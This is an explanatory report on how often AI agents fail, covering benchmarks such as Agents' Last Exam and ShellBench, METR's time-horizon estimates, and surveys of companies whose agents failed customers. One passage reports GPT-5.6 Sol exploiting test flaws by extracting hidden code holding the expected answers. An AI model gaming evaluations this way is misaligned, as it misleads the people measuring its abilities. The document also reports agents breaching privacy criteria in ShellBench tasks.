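| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These are real assignments in a working laboratory, unlike the tasks in most benchmarks. But the remaining 54% and 65% aren't task failure rates, because an agent that needed a person's help may still have finished the job. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that in OpenAI's previous report, in September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. The September report's success charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison.

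OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October, so the figures don't isolate changes in what the agents can do. The effect could be large, because success rates vary widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

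If researchers assigned only these two kinds of task and the agents never improved, an increase in monitoring from none of the work to 39% of it would still raise the overall success rate from 25% to 46%. That is almost exactly the increase OpenAI reports for the shorter tasks. Researchers may also give harder problems to agents they have come to trust, in which case the success rate would understate the improvement. The series therefore shows that OpenAI's researchers got more unaided work out of their agents, but not how much more capable the agents became.

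### Three out of four job tasks

The headline figure in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) comes from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. More than 250 professionals contributed to the benchmark, mostly by submitting projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The tasks cover 55 fields, from law to manufacturing. In one, the agent has to insert a running cheetah from one video convincingly into a video of a race, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out of each frame and matching the colours.

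The agent gets a task description, input files, a virtual computer with the relevant software, and up to five hours. A script then compares its work with a reference solution that the agent can't see. Many tasks have a preliminary condition, such as keeping a cutting tool's path free of collisions, and an agent that fails to meet it scores zero regardless of the rest of its work.

PYMNTS reported that Codex with GPT-5.5 had completed 26.2% of all 1,490 assignments. In fact the researchers ran only the public portion, about 150 tasks, and kept most of the rest private so that developers couldn't train models on them. The current version of the paper gives the same agent a pass rate of 24.0%. Its results differ greatly between the three levels of difficulty:

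| Level | Tasks | Passed in full | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

On the easiest level, the agent earned nearly two thirds of the available credit but finished little more than a third of the tasks. Partial credit can also show progress that the pass rate does not capture. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both failed every task on the hardest level, but GPT-5.4 scored 7.3% on average and GPT-5.5 scored 10.9%. Neither agent is any use on those tasks to a client who needs a finished product, but the average scores are more informative for judging whether agents are improving.

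Sun and colleagues also examined why Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, failed when running Opus 4.7. About three quarters of the failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that agents lack specialist knowledge more than the ability to carry out the steps. Agents often wrote an improvised script when a professional would have opened a specialised program. Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but most agents seldom used it.

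OpenAI's announcement reports a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, but this isn't comparable with the 24.0% reported by Sun and colleagues. OpenAI seems to have used a different measure or a different set of tasks, because it reports 48.7% for Fable 5, while Sun and colleagues reported 22.0% for the same model. Within OpenAI's own table, the score rose from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

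### Everyday tasks in ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on errands such as checking a bill or planning a trip. The researchers started with more than 10 million requests that people had made to personal AI assistants, grouped similar ones, and had developers build 100 tasks from the results. Each task comes with realistic files. A typical task has nearly 200, and some of these contradict each other or are out of date.

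The November preprint covered 53,100 attempts by 12 models. The December version covers 84,600 attempts by 19 models in five scaffolds, with three levels of effort. On average, 57.1% of attempts failed. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest failure rate averaged over all settings, at 37.5%.

An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task, and most tasks have between 5 and 13 criteria. The test is therefore demanding even when each criterion is easy. If an agent had a 94% chance of meeting each of eight criteria, independent of the others, it would pass about 61% of its attempts.

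In one task, the agent has to pick a restaurant that a group of people can all reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email mentions that it has a private event that evening. Another restaurant has a table available, but at a more distant branch. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, yet only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because the agent didn't follow the user's request to name the files that settled the choice. The task therefore has a 74% failure rate, even though agents failed to choose the right restaurant in only 2% of attempts.

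Some of the strictness concerns safety rather than paperwork. More than half of the criteria in the 90 tasks that a language model grades are about safety, such as keeping private information out of an email. Agents violated at least one safety criterion in 17.1% of all attempts, and in 11.2% of the attempts that were otherwise correct. Without the safety criteria, the average failure rate would fall from 57.1% to about 52%.

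Each agent attempted every task three times in each setting. Agents succeeded on all three attempts in 26.5% of cases and on at least one in 59.9%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 48.8% and 75.1%. About two thirds of its failed attempts came from cases in which it failed all three times, so its failures clustered on certain tasks, as failures did in *One Success Isn't Reliability*.

Newer models didn't always fail less often. GPT-6.2 Astra, released after GPT-6 Astra, failed 41.2% of attempts, compared with 37.5% for the older model. At the lowest effort level, the newer model failed 49.5% of the time and the older one 39.9%. At the highest, the newer model failed slightly less often, at 33.6% compared with 35.7%.

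### How harder tests hide progress

Researchers tend to move on to a harder benchmark once agents have nearly solved the current one, so the failure rates that get the most attention can stay high even while agents improve on each benchmark.

The same agent can fail about four times as often on a newer test as on an older one. Codex with GPT-5.5 fails about 18% of tasks on Terminal-Bench, the older test, but 76% on Agents' Last Exam. It fails 76.7% even on the part of Agents' Last Exam that agents can attempt through typed commands alone.

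A new version of a benchmark can have the same effect while keeping the old name. The 18% appears to come from the second version of Terminal-Bench, while OpenAI's announcement uses version 4.0. If the versions are ignored, the failure rate of OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench goes from 18% for GPT-5.5 to 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then to 42% for GPT-6 Astra. The rise from 18% to 63% is almost certainly due to the harder version, since GPT-5.6 Sol is a later model than GPT-5.5.

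OpenAI tested an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a newer one, GPT-6 Astra, on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Sol failed 21.5% of the time on the original test, and Astra never failed. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen the older flaws in training, so it built a second test from flaws of the previous three months. On that test, Sol failed 94.5% of the time and Astra 61.0%. Astra did better on both tests, but comparing Sol's result on the first with Astra's on the second would wrongly suggest that the failure rate had nearly tripled.

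The best results on tests that were new at the time form no clear trend:

| Test | Results from | Best agent or model | Task failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | 2024 | GPT-4o | About 39% |
| Remote Labor Index | Late 2025 | Best agent at launch | 97.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Mid-2026 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 76.0% |
| ShellBench | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% |

The best agent on ShellBench in 2026 failed at almost the same rate as the best agent on τ-bench's retail tasks in 2024. The 2024 agent followed a shop's written policy using a small set of tools, while the 2026 agent sorted through hundreds of conflicting files and was graded much more strictly. The similar percentages therefore reflect the benchmark designers' choice of tasks at least as much as the agents' ability.

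Headline failure rates can stay high even as agents improve, if researchers keep replacing tests with harder ones. Suppose every new test starts with an 80% failure rate, agents cut that by 20 points a year, and researchers replace the test when the rate reaches 40%. The headline rate will then move between 80% and 40% for as long as researchers can write harder tests.

Designers have good reason to work this way, because a test that every agent passes or every agent fails can't show which agent is best. Koc and colleagues ran two current models on each ShellBench task during development and considered the task's difficulty before accepting it. Sun and colleagues put the hardest tasks into a separate level, so the fact that most agents pass nothing there is partly a result of how they sorted the tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*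 that the designers of *GDPx*, a 206-task benchmark from November 2026, left out fields such as government and real estate to concentrate on those where they expect the most advanced models to matter most.

Newer tests have also moved closer to real work. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulated a company, with language models playing the agent's colleagues and pop-ups interrupting it on websites. The Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam use projects that professionals have completed. A high failure rate on these tests is therefore useful information about the jobs they represent, but it isn't evidence that agents have stopped improving.

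Changes to the tests can't explain every apparent plateau. The Remote Labor Index used the same projects throughout the six months when its scores stayed flat, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were tested on the same tasks in OpenClaw, and the Princeton reliability scores, which have changed slowly, compare models on fixed benchmarks.

### Measuring progress when the tests change

One way around the problem is to put many benchmarks on a common scale, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates how much harder a new test is than an old one from the results of models that have taken both. It can then compare models that never took the same test.

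By this measure, capability has risen steadily. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the top score had been growing by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier pace, the four-point gap between the two OpenAI models would represent about three and a half months of progress. Scores also vary by field. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The index covers far more than agents, and its scores can't be converted into failure rates on particular jobs.

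Another approach is to judge agents by the standard an employer already applies to people, which doesn't rise as models improve. In February 2026, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own tasks, and the AI failed all of them. Epoch AI then assembled a larger set of tasks from its regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

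That score is the share of grading criteria the models met, so it doesn't mean they completed 65% of the tasks. A report with sound data and a wrong conclusion could meet most of its criteria and still be unusable. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that then led the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

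## How does the failure rate depend on the length of the task?

Agents fail much more often on long tasks than on short ones. In March 2025, models succeeded almost every time on tasks that take a person less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Agents can now complete much longer tasks, but their users won't necessarily see fewer failures, because if people give a better agent longer tasks, it may fail as often as the old one did.

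### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts by measuring how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it estimates one. Time Horizon 1.1, the set METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks that take a person from one second to more than 20 hours.

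The agent attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time, t:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%, and β sets how steeply that rate falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both for each model. The 80% time horizon, the length at which the curve predicts 80% success, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

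A time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon is an average over tasks that can differ greatly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

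### Growth at 50% and at 80%

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with the 80% horizon growing at nearly the same rate. Growth then accelerated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's newest results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

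The table compares the two horizons for three earlier models. The first row comes from Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the second from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the third from tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), and the last from METR's March analysis (2026). The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is calculated backward from an adjusted figure in that analysis.

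| Model | METR figures from | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2026 | About 55 min | About 20 min | 36% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min | 10% |

In the March 2026 figures, the 50% horizon grew about 13-fold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon grew only 3.5-fold. The two models' task sets differed somewhat, but that alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

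METR nevertheless describes the two trends as very similar, and its March analysis gives a reason to distrust the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, although under METR's fitted curve such failures should be almost impossible for such a capable model. Those failures flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the agent's record was better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

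METR also tried giving every model the same β. That version predicted results on unseen tasks better than any of the alternatives. It also forces the two horizons to grow at the same rate, because the ratio between them depends only on β. So both horizons have grown quickly, and the evidence that the 80% horizon has fallen behind is weak. Agents do fail on easy tasks, though, and a company that wants a dependable agent might care more about those failures than about either horizon.

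### Uncertainty about the longest tasks

METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its Time Horizon 1.1 task set. When METR (2026) released the set in January, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It estimated the other lengths, and its March analysis suggests that one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that appear longest, which would make the best models' 50% horizons too long. Its rough correction shortens the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that model's uncorrected horizon.

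A handful of tasks can change the estimated horizon. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about seven, almost entirely because the model had done so well on a few public machine-learning tasks.

How cheating is scored can affect the estimated horizon even more. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. In June, METR (2026) calculated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

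The rate of growth in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, treating the times humans took in different ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%.

However, multiplying a time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

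Length is only part of what makes a task hard. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work. Its November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of these tests useful.

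### How small errors compound

A simple model explains why longer tasks fail more often. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. If errors are independent, the chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and for all n steps:

success rate = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it gets 99.9% of steps right, it completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time. The chance of completing n steps is p^n, where p is the accuracy per step, so the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points per step therefore makes the agent capable of tasks ten times as long. For this reason, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025)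 argues that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

Steps in real tasks are hard to count, so Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, uses human working time instead. In Ord's model, the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far it has already got. Let T be the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A task of length 2T is then two such stretches in a row, and the agent gets through both 25% of the time. In general:

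success rate = 2^(−t/T)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and T is the agent's half-life as well as its 50% time horizon. Rearranging it gives the longest task an agent can do at any required success rate, s:

t = T × log₂(1/s)

For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the results are:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours |
| 80% | 39 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
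| 99% | 1 minute 44 seconds |
| 99.9% | 10 seconds |

METR doesn't report 99% horizons. In January, METR (2026) explained that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. They can't be reliably calculated from 50% horizons either, because the result depends heavily on the curve used. For Claude Opus 4.6, Ord's formula would give a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's curve would give about 20 seconds.

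### Is the chance of failure per minute constant?

Ord's curve fitted the 2025 results about as well as METR's did, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also explains why both horizons doubled at the same rate, since halving the chance of failure per minute doubles both. On this curve, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. The two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25% and 36%, are close to that. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is much lower, at 10%, although the occasional failures on easy tasks may explain much of the difference.

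People's success rates don't follow the formula. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. If their chance of failure per minute were constant, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Later work found a weaker version of the same pattern in AI agents, whose chance of failure per minute apparently falls as a task goes on. Ord concluded in 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all.

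Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this conclusion doesn't follow from the curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and eight hours on the other half. It fails 55% of two-hour tasks. If that failure rate came from a single constant hazard, the agent would fail 80% of four-hour tasks. It fails only 64%, because almost all of its successes at that length come from the easier kind. The chance of failure therefore appears to fall during a task, even though it is constant for each kind. GPT-5 always solved a third of tasks around two hours long and never solved another third, which suggests that tasks really do differ this much. Ord raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2025.

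If an agent's chance of failure per minute were constant, passing all four of four attempts at a one-hour task would be as hard as passing one attempt at a four-hour task of the same kind. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of passing all four attempts would therefore be four times shorter than its 50% horizon. In METR's data, it is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, according to calculations by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites. Agents seem to do better on four attempts at a short task than on one attempt at a task four times as long, which would mean that their chance of failure per minute rises during a task.

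This reading relies on the assumptions that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones and that the first hour of a four-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task on its own. Zhao tested a version of the second assumption with two open reasoning models. Each experiment compared a task with one that asked for twice as many steps, and measured accuracy only on the steps they shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer task in all four experiments. The largest part of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists the models had to consult.

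In the compounding formula p^n, p falls as n rises, so long tasks fail even more often than they would if p were constant. But these were artificial tasks with steps that a program could check, and the effect on ordinary work could be larger or smaller.

### Repairing errors and making more of them

The compounding formula also assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake. An agent that writes faulty code can run it, read the error message and fix the problem, though some mistakes, such as a wrongly cancelled booking, can't be repaired. If an agent repairs half of its errors, it can complete tasks about twice as long, and if it repairs 90% of them, about ten times as long, even though it makes mistakes just as often. Kwa and colleagues name the ability to adapt to mistakes as one of the main reasons horizons have grown, along with greater reliability, better reasoning and better use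 of tools.

Errors can also lead to further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the knowledge they needed for a long task, so they could fail only in carrying out the steps. The models were more likely to make mistakes when the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Using a larger model didn't reduce it, but letting the model reason before each answer did. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that with reasoning switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3, an open Chinese model, was still fairly stable at the hundredth turn.

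Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it doesn't affect p^n, the chance of a flawless run. It does the most damage on tasks where the agent could otherwise have recovered, because it keeps adding errors that the agent must repair. Asking the agent to reconsider its work doesn't reliably fix the problem. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that models sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so testers should count the correct answers that become wrong as well as the wrong answers that get fixed.

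### Do people give better agents longer tasks?

Under Ord's formula, the failure rate depends only on how long a task is relative to the agent's 50% horizon:

| 50% horizon | Failure on one-hour tasks | Failure on two-hour tasks | Failure on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 hours | 16% | 29% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 8% | 16% | 29% |

When the horizon doubles from two hours to four, failures on one-hour tasks fall from 29% to 16%. But if users then switch to two-hour tasks, the failure rate returns to 29%. Each success now completes twice as much work, yet a survey of failure rates alone would show no improvement. Users' workload may not shrink either, because METR expects agents with longer horizons to fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to sort out.

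The best evidence that people do assign longer tasks comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Code, and it concerns only the longest jobs. A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does before it stops or a user interrupts. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, even when new models came out. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic attributes it partly to experienced users trusting the agent with more ambitious work and partly to product improvements. Data from another company, in Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, have a similar distribution, with a median session of one minute and a top 0.1% of more than an hour and a half.

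The longest turns became roughly 1.8 times as long in three months, which is about enough to cancel out the agents' improvement. Over the same period, the 50% horizon would have grown by a factor of about 1.6, at the doubling time of 129 days given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. This comparison is rough, because turn length measures how long the agent runs, while the horizon measures how long a person would need. Anthropic says the two aren't directly comparable, in a passage quoted by Ftrain.

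The typical turn hasn't become longer, so longer tasks can't explain why the failure rate on typical requests has stayed flat. But very short tasks seldom fail, so a few long tasks could account for many of the failures that users notice.

Horizons on real work may also be growing more slowly than METR's. If so, users who made their tasks only slightly longer would see no improvement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task their agents could complete 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 and 41 times shorter than projections from METR's trend, and OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October than those projections implied. Harder assignments could explain part of that slow growth, as with OpenAI's success rates.

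## What do companies report about agents that fail in use?

In 2026 surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, about half of companies said they had released an agent or other language-model feature that passed their own tests and then failed in front of a customer. The share was 50% in June, 49% in July and 61% in August. These figures cover agents in real use, which benchmarks only simulate. But they measure the share of companies affected, not the share of tasks that failed, and the rise in August is weak evidence that the problem got worse.

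### VentureBeat's three surveys

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports the June results. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* and a digest by the consultancy Renascence, *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), report the July results. Plumb reports the August results. A separate group of respondents answered each month.

| | June 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
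|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Passed internal tests, then failed a customer in the past year | 50% | 49% | 61% of those that test before release |
| Let agents make some production changes without human review, or plan to within a year | 66% | 75% of those that deploy agents | 56% of those that deploy agents |

A failure here could be a wrong answer, a broken workflow or some other lapse in quality. About a quarter of respondents in June, and 24% in July, had seen more than one. *The agent evaluation gap* divides the other half of the June respondents into 36% who had seen no such failure, 8% who ran no tests before release, and 6% who didn't track causes closely enough to know.

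### Was August really worse?

The August figure of 61% excludes companies that don't test before release, while the June figure of 50% includes them. Excluding them from the June figure would raise it to about 54%. As a share of all respondents, the August figure would be 56% if 92% of their companies ran such tests, as in June, and 50%, the same as the June figure, if 82% did.

Chance could account for the rest. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

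margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In this formula, p is the share of the n respondents who gave a particular answer. The margin is about 8 points for June and August and 9 for July. It is wider for a difference between two surveys because both results are uncertain. For the change from June to August, it is about 11 points, as large as the apparent rise. Excluding companies that don't test from both figures gives a rise of about 7 points and a margin of about 12.

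Even these margins of error understate the uncertainty, because the respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The formula doesn't account for changes in who volunteers, and that seems to have changed. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 38% of respondents in June, 44% in July and 53% in August. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Companies rarely change their software that fast, so the August group probably differed from the July group in other ways.

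The June and August surveys also overlap by about ten months, because each asked about the previous twelve. If the same companies had answered both, and each had the same chance of a failure every month, the results would require a sudden rise in failures. For half of the companies to have had a failure within a year, the chance would have to be 5.6% a month, or 11% over two months. For the yearly share to reach 61% by August, the chance over the two new months would have to be about 31%, roughly three times as high.

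An improvement would be just as hard to detect. If the monthly chance of a failure had halved at the end of June, the yearly share would have fallen only to 47% by August, well within the margin of error. The change from 50% in June to 49% in July is therefore no evidence that agents had stopped improving, although VentureBeat and Renascence both present it as an unchanged failure rate.

Companies can report only the failures they notice. In June, 23% of respondents had live monitoring that checked whether an agent's answers were right, while 51% monitored only whether the agent was running properly. The true share of respondents that had a failure could be higher than 50%, and better monitoring would raise the reported share even if the agents stayed the same.

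The split by company size has similar problems. In VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026), 54% of the 57 companies with at least 2,500 employees had a failure, compared with 48% of the 100 smaller ones. With so few companies, the margin of error on that 6-point difference is about 16 points. Large companies may also run more agents, which gives them more chances to have at least one failure.

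### Trust in testing, and plans to remove human review

In June, 5% of respondents (about 8 people) said they fully trusted automated evaluation. That share was likely to be low because the question asked which limitation most reduced their trust, and anyone who named even a minor one was not counted as fully trusting automated evaluation. The most common complaint, from 29%, was that test results match real outcomes poorly. By July, full trust had risen to 13% (about 14 people) and that complaint had fallen to 19%. According to VentureBeat, the increase in full trust came mainly from companies that had not had a customer-facing failure.

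Differently worded questions produce very different results. Harness (2026), which sells software for releasing code, commissioned a survey of 700 technology professionals at large enterprises, also in July. It reports that 74% were confident their testing would catch a failure serious enough to affect production, but only 19% had an automatic gate that blocks every bad release. A manager could easily be confident in their testing and still name a limitation when VentureBeat asks for one.

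VentureBeat also concluded from the July answers that a customer-facing failure makes companies quicker to remove human review. According to the headline of Renascence's digest, 85% of companies that had such a failure are removing it. The surveys can't establish that the failures were the cause. A company that relies heavily on agents has more opportunities for one to fail and more to gain from automating releases, so failures and the removal of review would be correlated even if failures made managers more cautious.

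Among companies that deploy agents, the share that allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them fell from 75% to 56% in August, and the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. Among all respondents, the share that allowed or planned unreviewed changes fell from 66% in June to 47% in August, a 19-point drop that is well outside the 11-point margin. Plans can change within a month, unlike a record of the past year's failures.

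Plumb checks whether the larger share of decision-makers could explain the drop, and finds that support also fell among decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. But the two groups may have differed in ways other than seniority. Companies probably did become more cautious, though perhaps by less than the figures suggest.

### What users told Applause

Applause, which sells software testing and so has a commercial interest in concern about AI quality, has asked users about their experiences each year. Applause (2025) reported that 65% of users had encountered a problem with generative AI within the past three months. Some of the problems appear in both the 2025 and 2026 results:

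| Problem | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misunderstood the prompt | 38% | 46% |
| The answer lacked detail | 40% | 41% |
| The AI hallucinated (stated something false as fact) | 32% | 40% |

The 2026 survey included more than 4,000 consumers. If both samples were random and about that size, the margin of error on each figure would be under two points, so chance wouldn't explain an eight-point rise in hallucinations. But the questions may have covered different periods. The 2025 results refer to the past three months, whereas Applause describes the 2026 figure as the share of users who experienced hallucinations "this year". That could mean this year's survey, but if the question covered a longer period, more users would have had hallucinations to report.

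Heavier use would have the same effect. If 1% of answers contain a hallucination, someone who gets 39 answers has a 32% chance of seeing at least one, and someone who gets 51 has a 40% chance. The whole rise could come from people using AI about 30% more. The share also fell between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, so the rise isn't part of a steady trend.

These users were mostly describing chatbots and similar tools. In 2025, just over 19% of the software professionals Applause surveyed said their organisations had started to build agents. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent that issues refunds has become more dependable.

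Applause also asks software professionals how many of their AI projects get beyond a trial. In Applause's *The State of Digital Quality in Testing AI 2026* (2026), 1,097 respondents estimated the share of their initiatives that had gone from proof of concept to full production:

| Share of initiatives in full production | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Over three quarters | 18.7% |
| Over half, up to three quarters | 21.6% |
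| Over a quarter, up to half | 25.3% |
| A tenth to a quarter | 18.6% |
| Under a tenth | 8.2% |
| Not sure | 7.6% |

Applause says in its press release that more than half of AI initiatives fail to reach full production. In the table, 52% of respondents said that half or less of their initiatives reached it. Taking the midpoint of each range gives an average of about 47%, which would make the press release roughly right, but the ranges are so wide that the average could be anywhere from 36% to 57%. The average also gives a company with two projects the same weight as one with two hundred, and some of the projects may still be in development. Many respondents belong to uTest, Applause's community of testers, so they may not be typical of people who build AI.

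### Agents that companies switched off

Companies seem to withdraw agents often. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries by Sinch, a communications platform. In the survey, 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent. Exposure of customer data was the most common trigger, followed by hallucinations or risk to the brand. In 16% of cases, the company couldn't work out what had gone wrong.

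Among companies with the most mature governance, the share was higher, at 81%. Their agents may be no worse than anyone else's. Companies with good controls are more likely to spot a problem and to have a way of switching the agent off, and they may also have more agents. A rollback can be a sign that supervision worked, so a high rollback rate doesn't necessarily mean a high failure rate.

Companies also withdraw working systems because of cost. In Applause's 2026 survey, 44.1% of respondents said their organisations had deactivated live AI features within the past year because the features cost more to run than they were worth to users.

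Companies also run into trouble when they replace the model inside an existing system. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports a separate VentureBeat survey from October, in which 47% of respondents said their company had done this within the past year. Of those, 45%, or about a fifth of all respondents, either had to rework the surrounding application because performance dropped or went back to the old model. The share was much the same in September, as expected, since the periods covered by the two surveys overlap by eleven months. Some companies may have caught the drop in testing, before any customer saw it.

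### Gartner's forecast that 40% of projects will be cancelled

In June 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate control of risks. Only the last reason has much to do with whether an agent makes mistakes, though articles about unreliable agents often quote the figure.

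The 40% figure was a prediction by Gartner's analysts, not a count of cancelled projects. It can be mistaken for a survey result because the same announcement included a poll of 3,412 people who had attended a Gartner webinar that January. In the poll, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI and 42% said it had invested conservatively, but these answers don't give a cancellation rate.

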